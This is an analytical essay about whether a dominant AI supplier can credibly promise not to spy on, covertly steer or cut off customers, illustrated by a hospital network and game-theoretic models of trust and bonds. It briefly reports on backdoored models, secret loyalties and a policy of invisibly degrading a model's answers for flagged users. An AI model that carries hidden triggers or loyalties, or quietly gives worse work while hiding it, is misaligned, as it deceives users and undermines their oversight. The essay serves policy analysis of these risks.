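# Can a dominant AI supplier credibly commit not to exploit its access to customers' systems?

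## What access does an AI supplier have, and how could it be exploited?

An AI supplier is a company or state that provides others with AI models, the chips that run them, the cloud computers that house the chips, or the software that connects a model to a customer's work. Unlike a firm that sells hospital beds, an AI supplier often keeps much control over its product after the sale, because the model runs on the supplier's computers or because the supplier keeps sending updates. *Privileged access* means a supplier's ability to observe, alter or disable a customer's system in ways the customer cannot fully see or block. *Exploitation* means using that access against the customer's interest.

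Suppliers commonly promise not to exploit their access to customers' systems. Customers rely more on that promise as they hand over more work, and most when the supplier has no real rival. Whether a dominant supplier can make the promise believable depends first on what it could do with its access.

Suppose doctors in a network of twelve hospitals send clinical notes to a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers and answers over the internet. The model drafts discharge letters and warns of dangerous drug combinations. The hospitals also use agents, AI programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The agents log in to the hospitals' systems with real passwords to book appointments, order supplies and file insurance claims.

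### The points of access

A hosted model lets its supplier see the most, since every prompt goes to the supplier's computers. The supplier then sets its own policy on what to keep. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, logs prompts and answers sent through its API (the interface through which customers' own software calls a model) for up to 30 days by default, to detect abuse. It does not train on them unless the customer opts in. Approved customers can have "zero data retention", under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor answers. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw a model from that arrangement for a particular customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read whatever its automated filters flag.

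Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and answers from its most capable Claude models, Fable and Mythos, for at least 30 days on every cloud that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse only shows up across many requests. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the consultancy Forrester, points out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had already negotiated. Anthropic now offers eligible customers a temporary exception, which it "may modify or withdraw".

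The supplier of a hosted model also decides which version customers get, and whether they get one at all. OpenAI shut down its Videos API on 24 September 2026. Anthropic passes some requests for Fable 5 to a weaker model.

Software updates let a supplier change what runs on its customers' own machines. A hospital that installs a supplier's desktop assistant will often let it update itself, and each update installs new code with the same permissions as the old code. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including some in hospitals. A supplier could use the same kind of access to cause harm deliberately.

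Downloading a model prevents much of this. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run on their own machines. Its maker cannot read the hospital's prompts or recall a copy on the hospital's disks. But anything the maker trained into the model stays there, which could include a *back door*, a hidden way for the supplier to enter, control or trigger a system. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats models that misbehave on a trigger phrase as already feasible. A subtler possibility is a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve someone other than the user or declared operator. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that one deployed model consulted a particular individual's views before answering some political questions.

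Chips carry firmware, low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power draw. The counters show how hard a chip is working but reveal little about the content of the work. Remote off-switches are much less advanced. Ansari rates on-chip metering, a family of designs that could halt a chip once it has used up a licensed allowance, as still needing research. One estimate in the paper is that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment another four years. These assessments cover only published designs, so they don't rule out a back door that a chipmaker has kept secret.

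Cloud providers have their own access to customers' systems. They already record chip-hours, hardware, network traffic and power draw for billing and fraud detection, and Ansari cites classifiers that used such data to identify AI training with 95% accuracy, at least when nobody was trying to fool them. Cloud providers also control the settings under which a model runs. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, blocks requests to Fable 5 unless the customer agrees to share data with the model's maker. A hospital that rents Claude through Amazon therefore has two suppliers with privileged access.

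Agents add the most access, because they need credentials. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* lists what one popular agent needs to work as designed: root files, passwords, API secrets, browser history, cookies, and every file and folder on the machine. The list follows from the tasks the agent performs, though Palo Alto sells security products and has a reason to sound alarmed. When an agent runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier in effect holds those credentials too. IAPS's *Kimi Claw* makes this point about the always-on agents that Moonshot, a Beijing company, announced in February 2026, which can observe and act on nearly everything a user does digitally. IAPS worries about American users of a Chinese service, but a Brazilian hospital using an American service could have much the same worry.

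### Four kinds of exploitation

Information security classifies threats by whether they damage confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has tampered with the system) or availability (the system works when needed). IAPS applies this scheme to AI, which gives three kinds of exploitation: spying, covert steering and cutting off service. A fourth kind, which the scheme doesn't cover, is a supplier using its position to take the customer's business.

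| Access point | Spying | Cutting off | Covert steering | Competing with the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software updates | Yes, by adding code that copies data | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the data copied |
| Downloaded weights | Only if the model can reach the network | No, for copies already made | Yes, through training before release | Hardly |
| Chips and firmware | Workload only, unless there is a back door | Off-switches still at the research stage | Difficult without a back door | Hardly |
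| Cloud administration | Yes: usage always, content in many set-ups | Yes | Yes, by changing settings or software | Yes, from usage patterns |
| Agents with passwords | Yes, whatever the agent can open | Yes | Yes, including actions in the customer's name | Yes |

**Spying.** The hospital's prompts contain diagnoses, and its agents' passwords give access to the billing system and staff records. A supplier could mine all this for profit or look up a particular patient, such as a cabinet minister. Any data the supplier keeps could later be used for spying, even though keeping it is not itself spying. This risk extends to health data, since OpenAI lets customers who have signed its health-data addendum process patient information in certain configurations even where OpenAI retains the data.

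If the supplier cuts off the service, the hospital's letters and drug warnings stop, and the AI agents leave claims half filed. The supplier can also gain without stopping the whole service, by raising the possibility when the contract comes up for renewal or by withdrawing only the version that the hospital's doctors have spent a year testing.

In **covert steering**, the supplier keeps the service running but uses it to benefit someone other than the customer. The model might recommend one manufacturer's drug when another would work equally well, or give slightly worse advice to a hospital that competes with one of the supplier's partners. Any single answer would look like an ordinary judgement or mistake.

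In June 2026, Anthropic introduced limits on requests about building frontier AI systems, which it described in the system card for Fable 5 (the long safety document published with the model). Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording, under which the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Instead of refusing, Anthropic would make the model less effective, for instance by altering the customer's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or adding a small trained adjustment to its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

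Within days of protests from AI researchers, Anthropic reversed the policy and apologised. It said that flagged requests would now pass visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic also revised its *System Card* (2026), which explains that the company does not want to speed up rival developers who may lack matching safeguards.

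People could disagree about whether the original policy amounted to exploitation. Anthropic had disclosed it, though deep in a 319-page document, and its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models. But a researcher whom the filter flagged by mistake would have received worse work with no way to find out. The episode shows that a supplier can degrade a hosted model for chosen customers, and that outsiders would have struggled to detect this if Anthropic had not published the policy.

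**Competing with the customer.** A supplier that sees which of the hospital's tasks its agents do well, and what insurers pay for them, could sell the same service to insurers directly. It could also keep its best model for its own products. OpenAI has already moved into health care. Its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists ChatGPT for Healthcare among the company's products. This is ordinary business and no evidence that OpenAI has misused anyone's data, but it gives a supplier a motive to exploit its access that a maker of hospital beds lacks. The contracts are also lopsided. Anthropic bans customers from using Claude to build rival AI systems, a restriction it calls standard in the industry, while a supplier can enter its customers' trades unless a contract forbids it.

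### Open or covert, and on whose behalf

Open exploitation is exploitation the customer notices, such as a shutdown, a price rise under threat or a change of terms. It can do great damage, but the hospital knows what happened and who did it, and can complain, sue or leave. If the exploitation is covert, the hospital doesn't notice it and so can't respond. Spying and steering are usually covert, cutting off service is usually open, and taking a customer's business can begin with hidden use of its data and end in a public product launch. Cutting off service can also be covert, for example if a supplier reduced the hospital's service by 5% and blamed heavy traffic.

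The risk also depends on who wants the exploitation. A company acting for itself weighs the gain against lost sales. Its *home government*, the government with legal power over it, may care little about those sales and may be able to order the company to act. In June 2026, for example, Amazon's cloud withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users at Anthropic's request, and Anthropic cited a US export-control directive (InfoQ, 2026). Moonshot is likewise subject to Chinese law. Honest managers at the supplier are therefore not enough to protect the hospital, since they might still receive an order.

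The two motives can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic defended its limits on AI development work by citing both its terms against competing systems and national security, saying it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason mattered.

### What makes a supplier dominant

A supplier is *dominant* when its customers have no alternative of similar quality at similar cost. Dominance depends on the customer as much as on the supplier's size.

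A few American companies lead the AI market at the end of 2026, but none is dominant on every measure. Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates in *2026* (2026) that businesses are spending on AI at an annual rate of $177 billion. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* for China's National Business Daily, reports Menlo's estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on language models through APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The order is different for agent platforms. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that in an August survey of 162 businesses, 33% named OpenAI as their main platform for running agents, 24% named Google and 11% named Anthropic.

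The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed frontier by 93 days, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, by 177. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January. Kimi launched in October at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on one independent index, against 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On these numbers, there is an alternative of similar quality and cost.

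According to Menlo's figures, open models handle 19% of the text that American businesses process with AI but receive only 4% of the spending, and closed models cost more than five times as much on average. Businesses that pay the higher price presumably think closed models are better or that switching would be too much trouble.

For the hospital, the difficulty of switching suppliers may matter more than a three-month lag. It would have to test the new model on its own cases, rebuild its agents' connections and sign new privacy agreements. Using Kimi through Moonshot's own service would send patient notes to a company under Chinese law. The hospital could run the weights itself, but it would then need the machines and the staff. A supplier with three strong rivals can therefore still be dominant over a customer that already relies on it.

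A European hospital can switch from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google, but all three answer to the US government. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, though such countries might preserve some choice by acting together. The economist Allas (2026) is less worried, arguing in the essay *AI and sovereignty* that substitutes are more common than people think. Allas cites a McKinsey finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of concentrated trade. That figure covers all kinds of goods, and frontier AI, with two leading countries, may well belong in the remaining quarter.

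### Cheap talk and credible commitment

Suppose the supplier's sales director tells the hospital, "We will never read your patients' notes." If nobody outside the company could discover a breach, and nothing would happen to the company if somebody did, the promise is *cheap talk*, a statement the company can make or break without penalty. The director may be sincere, but the hospital can't tell from the promise, because a dishonest director would say the same thing.

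A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to believe because the promiser will have an interest in keeping it or will be unable to break it. The supplier could agree to pay the hospital a large sum for any breach and give an auditor the means to detect one, so that reading the notes would cost the supplier more than it gained. Alternatively, the supplier could arrange never to hold the notes in readable form.

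Under ordinary zero data retention, OpenAI processes a request and promises not to keep it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previews a design that goes further. Automated systems look for misuse across many requests, while the stored content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or, in a version still under development, on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive a short signal about the type of risk but cannot open the text.

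If the design works as described, the hospital no longer has to trust OpenAI not to exploit its stored notes, though it still has to trust the description. The model still processes each new prompt on OpenAI's computers, and customer-held keys do not stop OpenAI from steering the answers or ending the service.

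## Why is a supplier's promise not believable by itself?

A hospital depends on its supplier's word for honest answers and continued service. Economists study this kind of dependence with the *trust game*, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who then decides whether to honour or abuse that reliance. David Kreps used the game in a 1990 chapter on corporate culture to explain why a company's reputation has value.

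### The trust game

Suppose the hospital network is deciding whether to buy an AI service. After paying for it, the hospitals would be $10 million a year better off than with the next-best option, and the supplier would make a profit of $10 million a year. Once the hospitals have connected their systems, the supplier could exploit its access, for example by selling patient data. It would gain a further $50 million, and the hospitals would lose $90 million.

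| | Hospitals | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals don't buy | 0 | 0 |
| Hospitals buy, supplier honours its promise | 10 | 10 |
| Hospitals buy, supplier exploits its access | −90 | 60 |

We can predict the outcome by working backwards from the last decision. If the hospitals buy, the supplier gets 10 by honouring its promise or 60 by exploiting its access, so it exploits. The hospitals can foresee this and expect to lose 90 if they buy, so they don't buy. Both sides end up with nothing, although an honest deal would have given each of them 10. A promise before the sale doesn't help, because it doesn't change any of the payoffs in the table.

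The supplier also loses when nobody buys, so it may want to limit its own freedom. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. Schelling describes a similar problem between a kidnapper and a victim. The kidnapper would like to release the victim, and the victim would gladly promise not to inform the police, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding. One solution is for the victim to do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could reveal it if the victim talked. This gives the kidnapper a *bond*, something of value that a promiser forfeits by breaking the promise.

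*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a government with good aims and full foresight faces this problem. In one example, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, and it could announce that it will never build flood defences there. But people know that once the houses are standing, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build, and the government then builds dams and levees. The plan was the best one when the government announced it, but not after people had acted. Kydland and Prescott recommend rules that take the later choice away, such as a law against building on the plain.

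A well-meaning AI supplier can also go back on its terms. Anthropic, for instance, overrode its customers' zero-retention agreements to catch misuse. A hospital that had connected its systems under the old terms could reasonably wonder what other good reasons for overriding them might come up later.

Many people keep promises they could profitably break. *The Trust Paradox* (James 2001), a survey of the economics of trust, notes that people in experiments often cooperate more than the theory predicts, and describes models that add guilt or shame to the players' payoffs. Managers who would be ashamed to sell patient data might turn down the 50 without outside pressure. But the hospitals can't observe shame, and the managers who feel it may leave.

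James also describes contracts that would change the supplier's choice. Under a contract with penalties, the customer pays to monitor the supplier, and a third party punishes exploitation. This works if the penalty is larger than the gain from exploitation, 50 in the example, and if monitoring costs the hospitals less than the 10 the service is worth to them. The customer could instead reward the supplier for honesty, but the reward would also have to exceed 50, far more than the service is worth, whereas an honest supplier never has to pay the penalty.

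A moderate penalty could do harm, however. In a model by Bohnet, Frey and Huck that James reports, weak enforcement fosters a preference for being trustworthy, but medium enforcement crowds it out.

### When honesty pays

The table covers a single sale. A supplier that hopes to sell again next year risks future profits by exploiting a customer, and that risk can outweigh the gain.

Let G be the supplier's one-time gain from exploitation, and V the value today of all its profits after this year. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, a dollar the year after is worth 81 cents, and so on. If the supplier earns profits of 10 a year from next year onwards, then V = 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + ... = 90.

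Let p be the probability that customers detect the exploitation, r the share of the supplier's business that stays after exposure, and F the bond. If the supplier is honest, it gets this year's profit plus V. If it exploits its access, it gets this year's profit plus G, and what follows depends on detection. With probability 1 − p nobody finds out and the supplier keeps V too. With probability p, it keeps only rV and forfeits F. On average, exploitation therefore costs the supplier p times the sum of the lost business, (1 − r)V, and the bond. Honesty pays at least as well as exploitation when

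G ≤ p[(1 − r)V + F]

Kreps (1990) covers the simplest case of this condition, in which detection is certain, there is no bond, and cheated customers never come back. The seller earns 1 from each honest sale and 2 from a dishonest one, so the gain from cheating, G, is 1. The seller stays honest if the discount factor is at least one half.

With the hospital's supplier, small changes are enough to reverse the result:

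| Situation | G | p | r | F | Expected cost of exploiting | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain detection, every customer leaves | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 90 | Yes |
| Even odds of detection | 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 45 | No |
| Even odds of detection, with a bond | 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 55 | Yes |
| Certain detection, half the business stays | 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 45 | No |
| Larger gain | 200 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 90 | No |
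| Larger gain, with a bond | 200 | 1 | 0 | 110 | 200 | Just |

The chance of detection, p, has the most influence because it multiplies both the lost business and the bond. In the last row, where detection is certain, the smallest bond that deters exploitation is 110. If the chance of detection were one half, the bond would have to be 310. For the original gain of 50 and a detection chance of one in ten, it would have to be 410, more than eight times the gain. If customers could not detect exploitation at all, no bond would be large enough.

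Schelling offers a partial solution to this problem. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot can't check how the seller voted, so the buyer may have to pay according to who wins the election. The parties tie the deal to something they can observe, even if it isn't what they care about. Similarly, a hospital could forbid its supplier to hold certain passwords instead of forbidding it to misuse them, because an inspector might be able to check whether the supplier holds them.

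Dominance changes both V and r. A dominant supplier earns more, so it has more to lose, but its customers have trouble leaving. Suppose dominance doubles the supplier's yearly profit to 20, raising V to 180, and lets it keep 80% of its business after a scandal. Exposure would then cost it only 36, and exploitation would be profitable.

Having many customers also helps less than one might expect, because it discourages isolated abuses more than general ones. If a supplier had a hundred customers like the hospital network and all of them would leave after one scandal, exploiting one of them would risk 9,000 to gain 50. But exploiting all hundred at once would gain 5,000, which is the same proportion of the supplier's future business as when it had only one customer.

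The condition also assumes a patient supplier. With a discount factor of 0.8, V drops to 40, and the supplier would exploit its access even if detection were certain. The break-even discount factor is about 0.83. A company near bankruptcy may be this impatient, and so may managers who expect to leave within a year or two. In Kreps's model, people who won't stay long can still have a reason to be honest if they own a business name they can sell. A seller buys a name with a clean record and can resell it for the same price if the record stays clean, but any abuse makes it worthless. With the payoffs of 1 and 2, the seller behaves honestly if the name costs more than 1. The founders of an AI company who plan to sell their shares next year have a similar reason to protect its reputation, provided the buyers would hear about any abuse.

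Repeated dealings don't make the promise believable if everyone knows when they will end. In the last year the supplier would have no future business to lose, so it would exploit its access. The hospitals foresee this and don't buy that year. The supplier then has nothing to lose by exploiting its access the year before, so the hospitals don't buy then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A supplier that expects to stop needing its customers by some date is in much the same position.

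Schelling suggests dividing a large deal into small ones, so that neither side risks much at once. Two donors who each fear that the other will back out of a million-dollar gift can take turns giving small amounts. Similarly, a hospital could let an AI agent order supplies at first and read patient records only later. This keeps G small in the early years, but access accumulates, unlike donations. After several good years the supplier may hold every password the hospital has, and G is then as large as if the hospital had handed them all over on the first day. To keep G small, the hospital has to take back old access as it grants new access.

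Even when the condition holds, customers may not buy. If every hospital expects exploitation and stays away, the supplier has no future sales to protect, so the hospitals' suspicion is reasonable. Under the condition, honesty can be in the supplier's interest if customers trust the supplier, but the condition does not explain how they come to trust it.

### How sure the customer has to be

The hospitals can't see G, p or r, so they have to judge the probability q that the supplier is honest. If they buy, they gain 10 with probability q and lose 90 with probability 1 − q. Buying is worthwhile if 10q is at least 90(1 − q), so q must be at least 0.9. With these figures, a hospital that is 85% sure its supplier is honest should decline.

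The threshold depends on what the customer would do without the supplier. The 10 is the service's advantage over the next-best option. If the only alternative were no comparable AI, the advantage might be 90, and the hospitals should then buy even if they thought the supplier was only 50% likely to be honest. A dominant supplier can therefore sell to customers who don't much believe its promises, which gives it less reason to bind itself. Distrust still hurts it, because wary customers will keep their most sensitive work away from it, and governments may pay for alternatives.

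Even if a supplier has a strong reason to be honest, customers need to be able to see that reason. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) analyses deals in which only the promiser knows how much it would lose by breaking its word. The main example is a borrower who offers investors an interest rate. If the borrower defaults, a court seizes its assets and gives them to the investors, so a borrower with more assets has more to lose and can credibly promise a higher rate. By Li's formulas, a borrower with publicly known assets of 0.75 (in the model's units) can credibly offer 50% interest, which attracts enough money for it to earn 0.25. A borrower with known assets of 0.24 can credibly offer only 20%, and earns 0.16.

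Now suppose investors can't see the assets. If the richer borrower offered 50%, the poorer one would make the same offer, collect the larger investment and default. Li proves that both types end up offering 20% and earning 0.16. In general, everyone gets the terms that would suit the least committed type.

By the same logic, hospitals that cannot tell which suppliers have a great deal to lose will assume that every supplier has little to lose. An internal rule that would ruin any executive who approved spying won't make the supplier more believable if outsiders can't check that the rule exists. A minimum penalty in public law would help every supplier, because customers would know that even the supplier with the least to lose faced that penalty. Li's model covers a single deal and relies on a standard assumption about how investors interpret an unexpected offer. Li notes that earlier models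 of long relationships reached the opposite conclusion, that private information does affect the terms. Hospitals that have dealt with a supplier for years may therefore be less pessimistic.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A supplier can also try to convince customers by publicly accepting a cost. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for political leaders to do this in a crisis. They can *tie their hands* by creating a cost that they will incur only if they don't follow through, such as the anger of voters, or they can *sink costs* by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that these differ both in when leaders incur the cost and in whether it depends on their later conduct, so two more combinations are possible.

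| Signal | When the supplier pays | Does the cost depend on its conduct? | Example for an AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Spends a fortune on a safety laboratory |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Commits to fund public research for ten years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only after a breach | Agrees to large damages for spying |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the money by keeping its word | Leaves a deposit that it gets back after ten honest years |

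In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) used these four signals to study a much more extreme promise than a supplier's. They imagine that the United States is about to gain overwhelming power through AI, enough to threaten other states' survival. A rival that fears this might attack first, so the United States would want to reassure it. Patell and Guest stress that such power may not be technically possible, but fear of it could still cause a war.

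Their model has two states. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first sends a signal that lowers its own payoff by m. State B sees the signal and decides whether to attack before A becomes too strong. An attack would lower each side's payoff by c. If B holds back, A acquires overwhelming power and chooses whether to use it against B. Using it would leave B worse off than an early war would. An aggressive A would gain D from using it, and a restrained A would gain nothing.

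If A ties its hands, it loses m only if it turns its power against B. An aggressive A gains D − m by doing so and zero by leaving B alone, so it leaves B alone if m is at least as large as D. B then has no reason to attack. It can't tell whether A is aggressive or restrained, because both types make the same commitment, but both will keep it. If m is smaller than D, an aggressive A will make the commitment anyway, wait until it is strong and then break it, because it still gains D − m. The commitment could reveal A's type only if an aggressive A so feared losing its lead that it would rather fight now than leave its power unused. It might then refuse a heavy commitment that a restrained A would accept.

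Sunk costs fail altogether in this setting. Suppose war would cost A 20, and an aggressive A would gain 100 by dominating B. A restrained A would pay up to 20 for a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also get its chance to dominate. B learns nothing from the spending, because an aggressive A would spend as much as a restrained one. The spending also doesn't change what A wants to do later, since the money is gone either way. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Reducible costs work under the same condition as tied hands, with m at least equal to D. Patell and Guest consider them among the more promising signals because they don't depend on voters or foreign governments to punish A.

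People don't always reason this way. In Quek's experiments, all four signals, including sunk costs, raised perceived credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. These results don't contradict Patell and Guest, because Quek studied signals of resolve, where sunk costs can be informative. But they suggest that an expensive gesture might reassure customers even if it gives the supplier no new reason to keep its promise.

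Sunk costs are viewed more favorably in marketing. *No Pain, No Gain* (Kirmani and Rao, 2000), a review of how firms signal product quality, explains why heavy advertising can be good evidence of quality. A firm that sells a bad product will lose its customers after their first purchase and never earn back what it spent, so only a firm with a good product can afford the campaign. The signal works only if sending it is more profitable than staying quiet for the good firm and less profitable for the bad one.

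In the hospital example, a sunk cost can distinguish an honest supplier from a dishonest one only if the honest one gains more from being trusted. An honest supplier that wins the hospitals' trust can expect 100, made up of 10 in profit this year and 90 later. One that plans to exploit them in the first year and then disappear can expect 60. If both first had to spend 70 on something useless, the honest supplier would still come out 30 ahead and the dishonest one would lose 10. But if exploitation were worth 200, the dishonest supplier could expect 210, and any sunk cost large enough to deter it would also deter the honest supplier. Patell and Guest's state is in this second situation, because an aggressive state gains most from being believed.

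Kirmani and Rao add that signals of this kind suit products whose quality is fixed, because the buyer needs to learn only once what the seller is like. Where the seller can change quality from one sale to the next, they say the solution is incentives. An AI supplier can change its conduct with any software update, so a signal that proved it honest this year would not show that it will be honest next year. A warranty, which Kirmani and Rao class as a signal that costs the firm money only if its claim is false, comes closer to what a hospital needs.

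### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest identify two further difficulties, which overwhelming power makes worse. The *power shift* problem is that a signal has to work in a future where the promiser is much stronger than it is today. A country's behaviour while others can still resist it may be a poor guide to its behaviour when they can't. Penalties also lose their force, because a deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made many times richer. Audiences may not punish a broken promise either. American voters may not mind one made to an adversary, especially if the United States profits from breaking it, and foreign governments may have no means of punishment left.

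The supplier gains power as the customer hands over more of its work. If the supplier's gain from exploiting its access grows from 200 to 1,000, the bond needed to deter it rises from 110 to 910, even if detection is certain and every customer is ready to leave. In practice, fewer customers would be able to leave by then, so the bond would have to be larger still. A contract that fixes a penalty in dollars at the start therefore becomes weaker every year that the customer's dependence grows.

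The *type shift* problem is that the promiser may change. Most signalling models assume that whether a state is restrained or aggressive never changes, but new leaders can take office, and power can change existing leaders. In Patell and Guest's model, state B should refrain from attacking a restrained state A only if the probability that A turns aggressive is at most B's loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If B would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it can tolerate up to a 20% chance.

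The hospitals' 90% threshold follows from the same arithmetic. Compared with an honest deal, not buying leaves them 10 worse off and exploitation leaves them 100 worse off, so they can accept at most a 10% chance of exploitation. Suppose they are 95% sure that the present managers are honest and think there is a 10% chance that dishonest ones will replace them before the contract ends. The probability that the managers are honest for the whole contract is then 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, so the hospitals shouldn't sign, although they would if the present managers were certain to stay.

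Type shift is dangerous only if the penalty for breaking the promise is too small to deter the new leaders. In the version where A ties its hands with a penalty larger than D, even an aggressive state holds back, so a restrained state that turned aggressive would too. Patell and Guest's calculation matters when new leaders would gain more from breaking the promise than the penalty was meant to cover. A supplier can reduce this risk by setting its bond high enough to deter the worst owner or manager it might plausibly have, though honest managers may see little reason to stake so much on their successors' behaviour.

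### From an overwhelming state to a dominant supplier

Patell and Guest's condition for tied hands, that the penalty m must be at least the gain D, is the same as the honesty condition when detection is certain. For a supplier, m is its lost business plus its bond. A state that attacked its rivals would be noticed, but a supplier that spied on a hospital or steered its answers might not be, so the supplier's penalty has to exceed its gain by enough to make up for undiscovered breaches.

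In other respects, a supplier's promise is easier to make credible than a dominant state's. State B in the model chooses once, between war and trusting a state that will soon be too strong to resist. A hospital can refuse to buy, buy only a little, or stop next year, all without risking war. The supplier also usually wants to sell again. And because a company can't put itself beyond the reach of every court, it can be made to pay damages, which lets it bind itself in ways an overwhelmingly strong state can't.

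Patell and Guest are more hopeful when they relax their assumptions. A rival needs much less reassurance if it doubts that the United States will gain overwhelming power or would want to abuse it. If the rival expects to catch up, the promise has to hold only until then. Both points apply to AI suppliers. Customers with the hospitals' figures need only 90% confidence. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the closed ones, so a supplier's technical lead may also be brief. But a hospital that would need years to rebuild its systems on another model will need the promise to last that long.

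These advantages shrink when the supplier's home government wants the exploitation. A court that would normally award the hospital damages against a company may be unable or unwilling to do so if the company was obeying a lawful secret order. In the honesty condition, G then belongs to the government while V and F belong to the company, so a bond large enough to keep the company honest may not deter the government.

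## Does the fear of losing customers keep a supplier honest?

Without a deposit or a large contractual penalty, the hospital network's only hold over its AI supplier is that the supplier wants the hospitals' business again next year. In the honesty condition, this is the future business a supplier loses when customers catch it exploiting its access.

### Reputation as a bond

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when the loss of repeat sales is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces contracts, that managers care only about money, and that when a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and stops buying its better goods.

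Even under these conditions, a firm in a perfectly competitive market cheats. Competition pushes the price down to cost, so the firm earns nothing extra on future sales and loses nothing if customers leave. Customers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality they can check before buying.

Honesty is more profitable than cheating when the price is far enough above cost. The gap between price and cost, or *price premium*, gives an honest firm a stream of income that ends once it cheats, so the premium works as a bond even though nobody has deposited anything. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths and jewellers earned high wages because customers trusted them with precious metals. A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, since a cheating firm collects the premium too. But a high enough price still makes honesty the more profitable choice, unless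 cheating would let the firm sell far more, over 20 times as much at a real interest rate of 5%.

In the hospital example, the service creates 20 a year in value, split equally between the hospitals and the supplier, so the supplier could raise its yearly profit to at most 20 before the hospitals left. Its future profits are worth nine times its yearly profit. If the hospitals are certain to detect exploitation and all leave, a yearly profit of 5.6 is enough to outweigh a gain of 50 from exploiting them. If they detect only one breach in ten, the supplier would need to earn 56 a year. Once the chance of detection falls below about 28%, no price the hospitals would accept can keep the supplier honest.

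High profits attract competitors, who would normally bid the premium away. Klein and Leffler argue that firms then put the money into assets that are worth little outside the firm, such as a heavily advertised brand. These assets act as a bond, because they lose their value if the firm cheats its customers. By this reasoning, an AI company's data centres are a weak bond, because someone else would rent them. Its spending on training is a stronger one, because that money is harder to recover if customers stop trusting the model. Closed models also cost far more than open ones, and their suppliers could lose whatever part of that price is profit.

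### Hostages

Firms can also create a bond deliberately. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) studies how companies use "hostages" to support trade, particularly where one side has made specialised investments that it can't reverse. For example, an AI supplier might build a data centre in Brazil, where a local court could freeze it after a breach. Williamson advises choosing a hostage that the giver values highly and the holder has little use for, because the holder might otherwise look for an excuse to keep it.

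Besides deterring a breach, hostages can serve as compensation and as signals. The survey *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, which also uses the trust game, covers both effects. Suppose the hospitals could prove any breach and would then receive the supplier's bond. A bond of 20 would cut their loss from 90 to 70, so they would need to be 87.5% sure of the supplier to buy, instead of 90%. With a bond of 80, they would need to be only 50% sure.

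A cash bond has the problem Williamson's advice addresses, because money is as useful to the hospitals as to the supplier. A hospital network short of cash might allege a breach that never happened. If the bond went to a charity instead, the hospitals would have no such motive, but they would get no compensation either. A neutral party could hold the money and judge disputes, if it had a way to find out what the supplier had done.

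### How a reputation wears out

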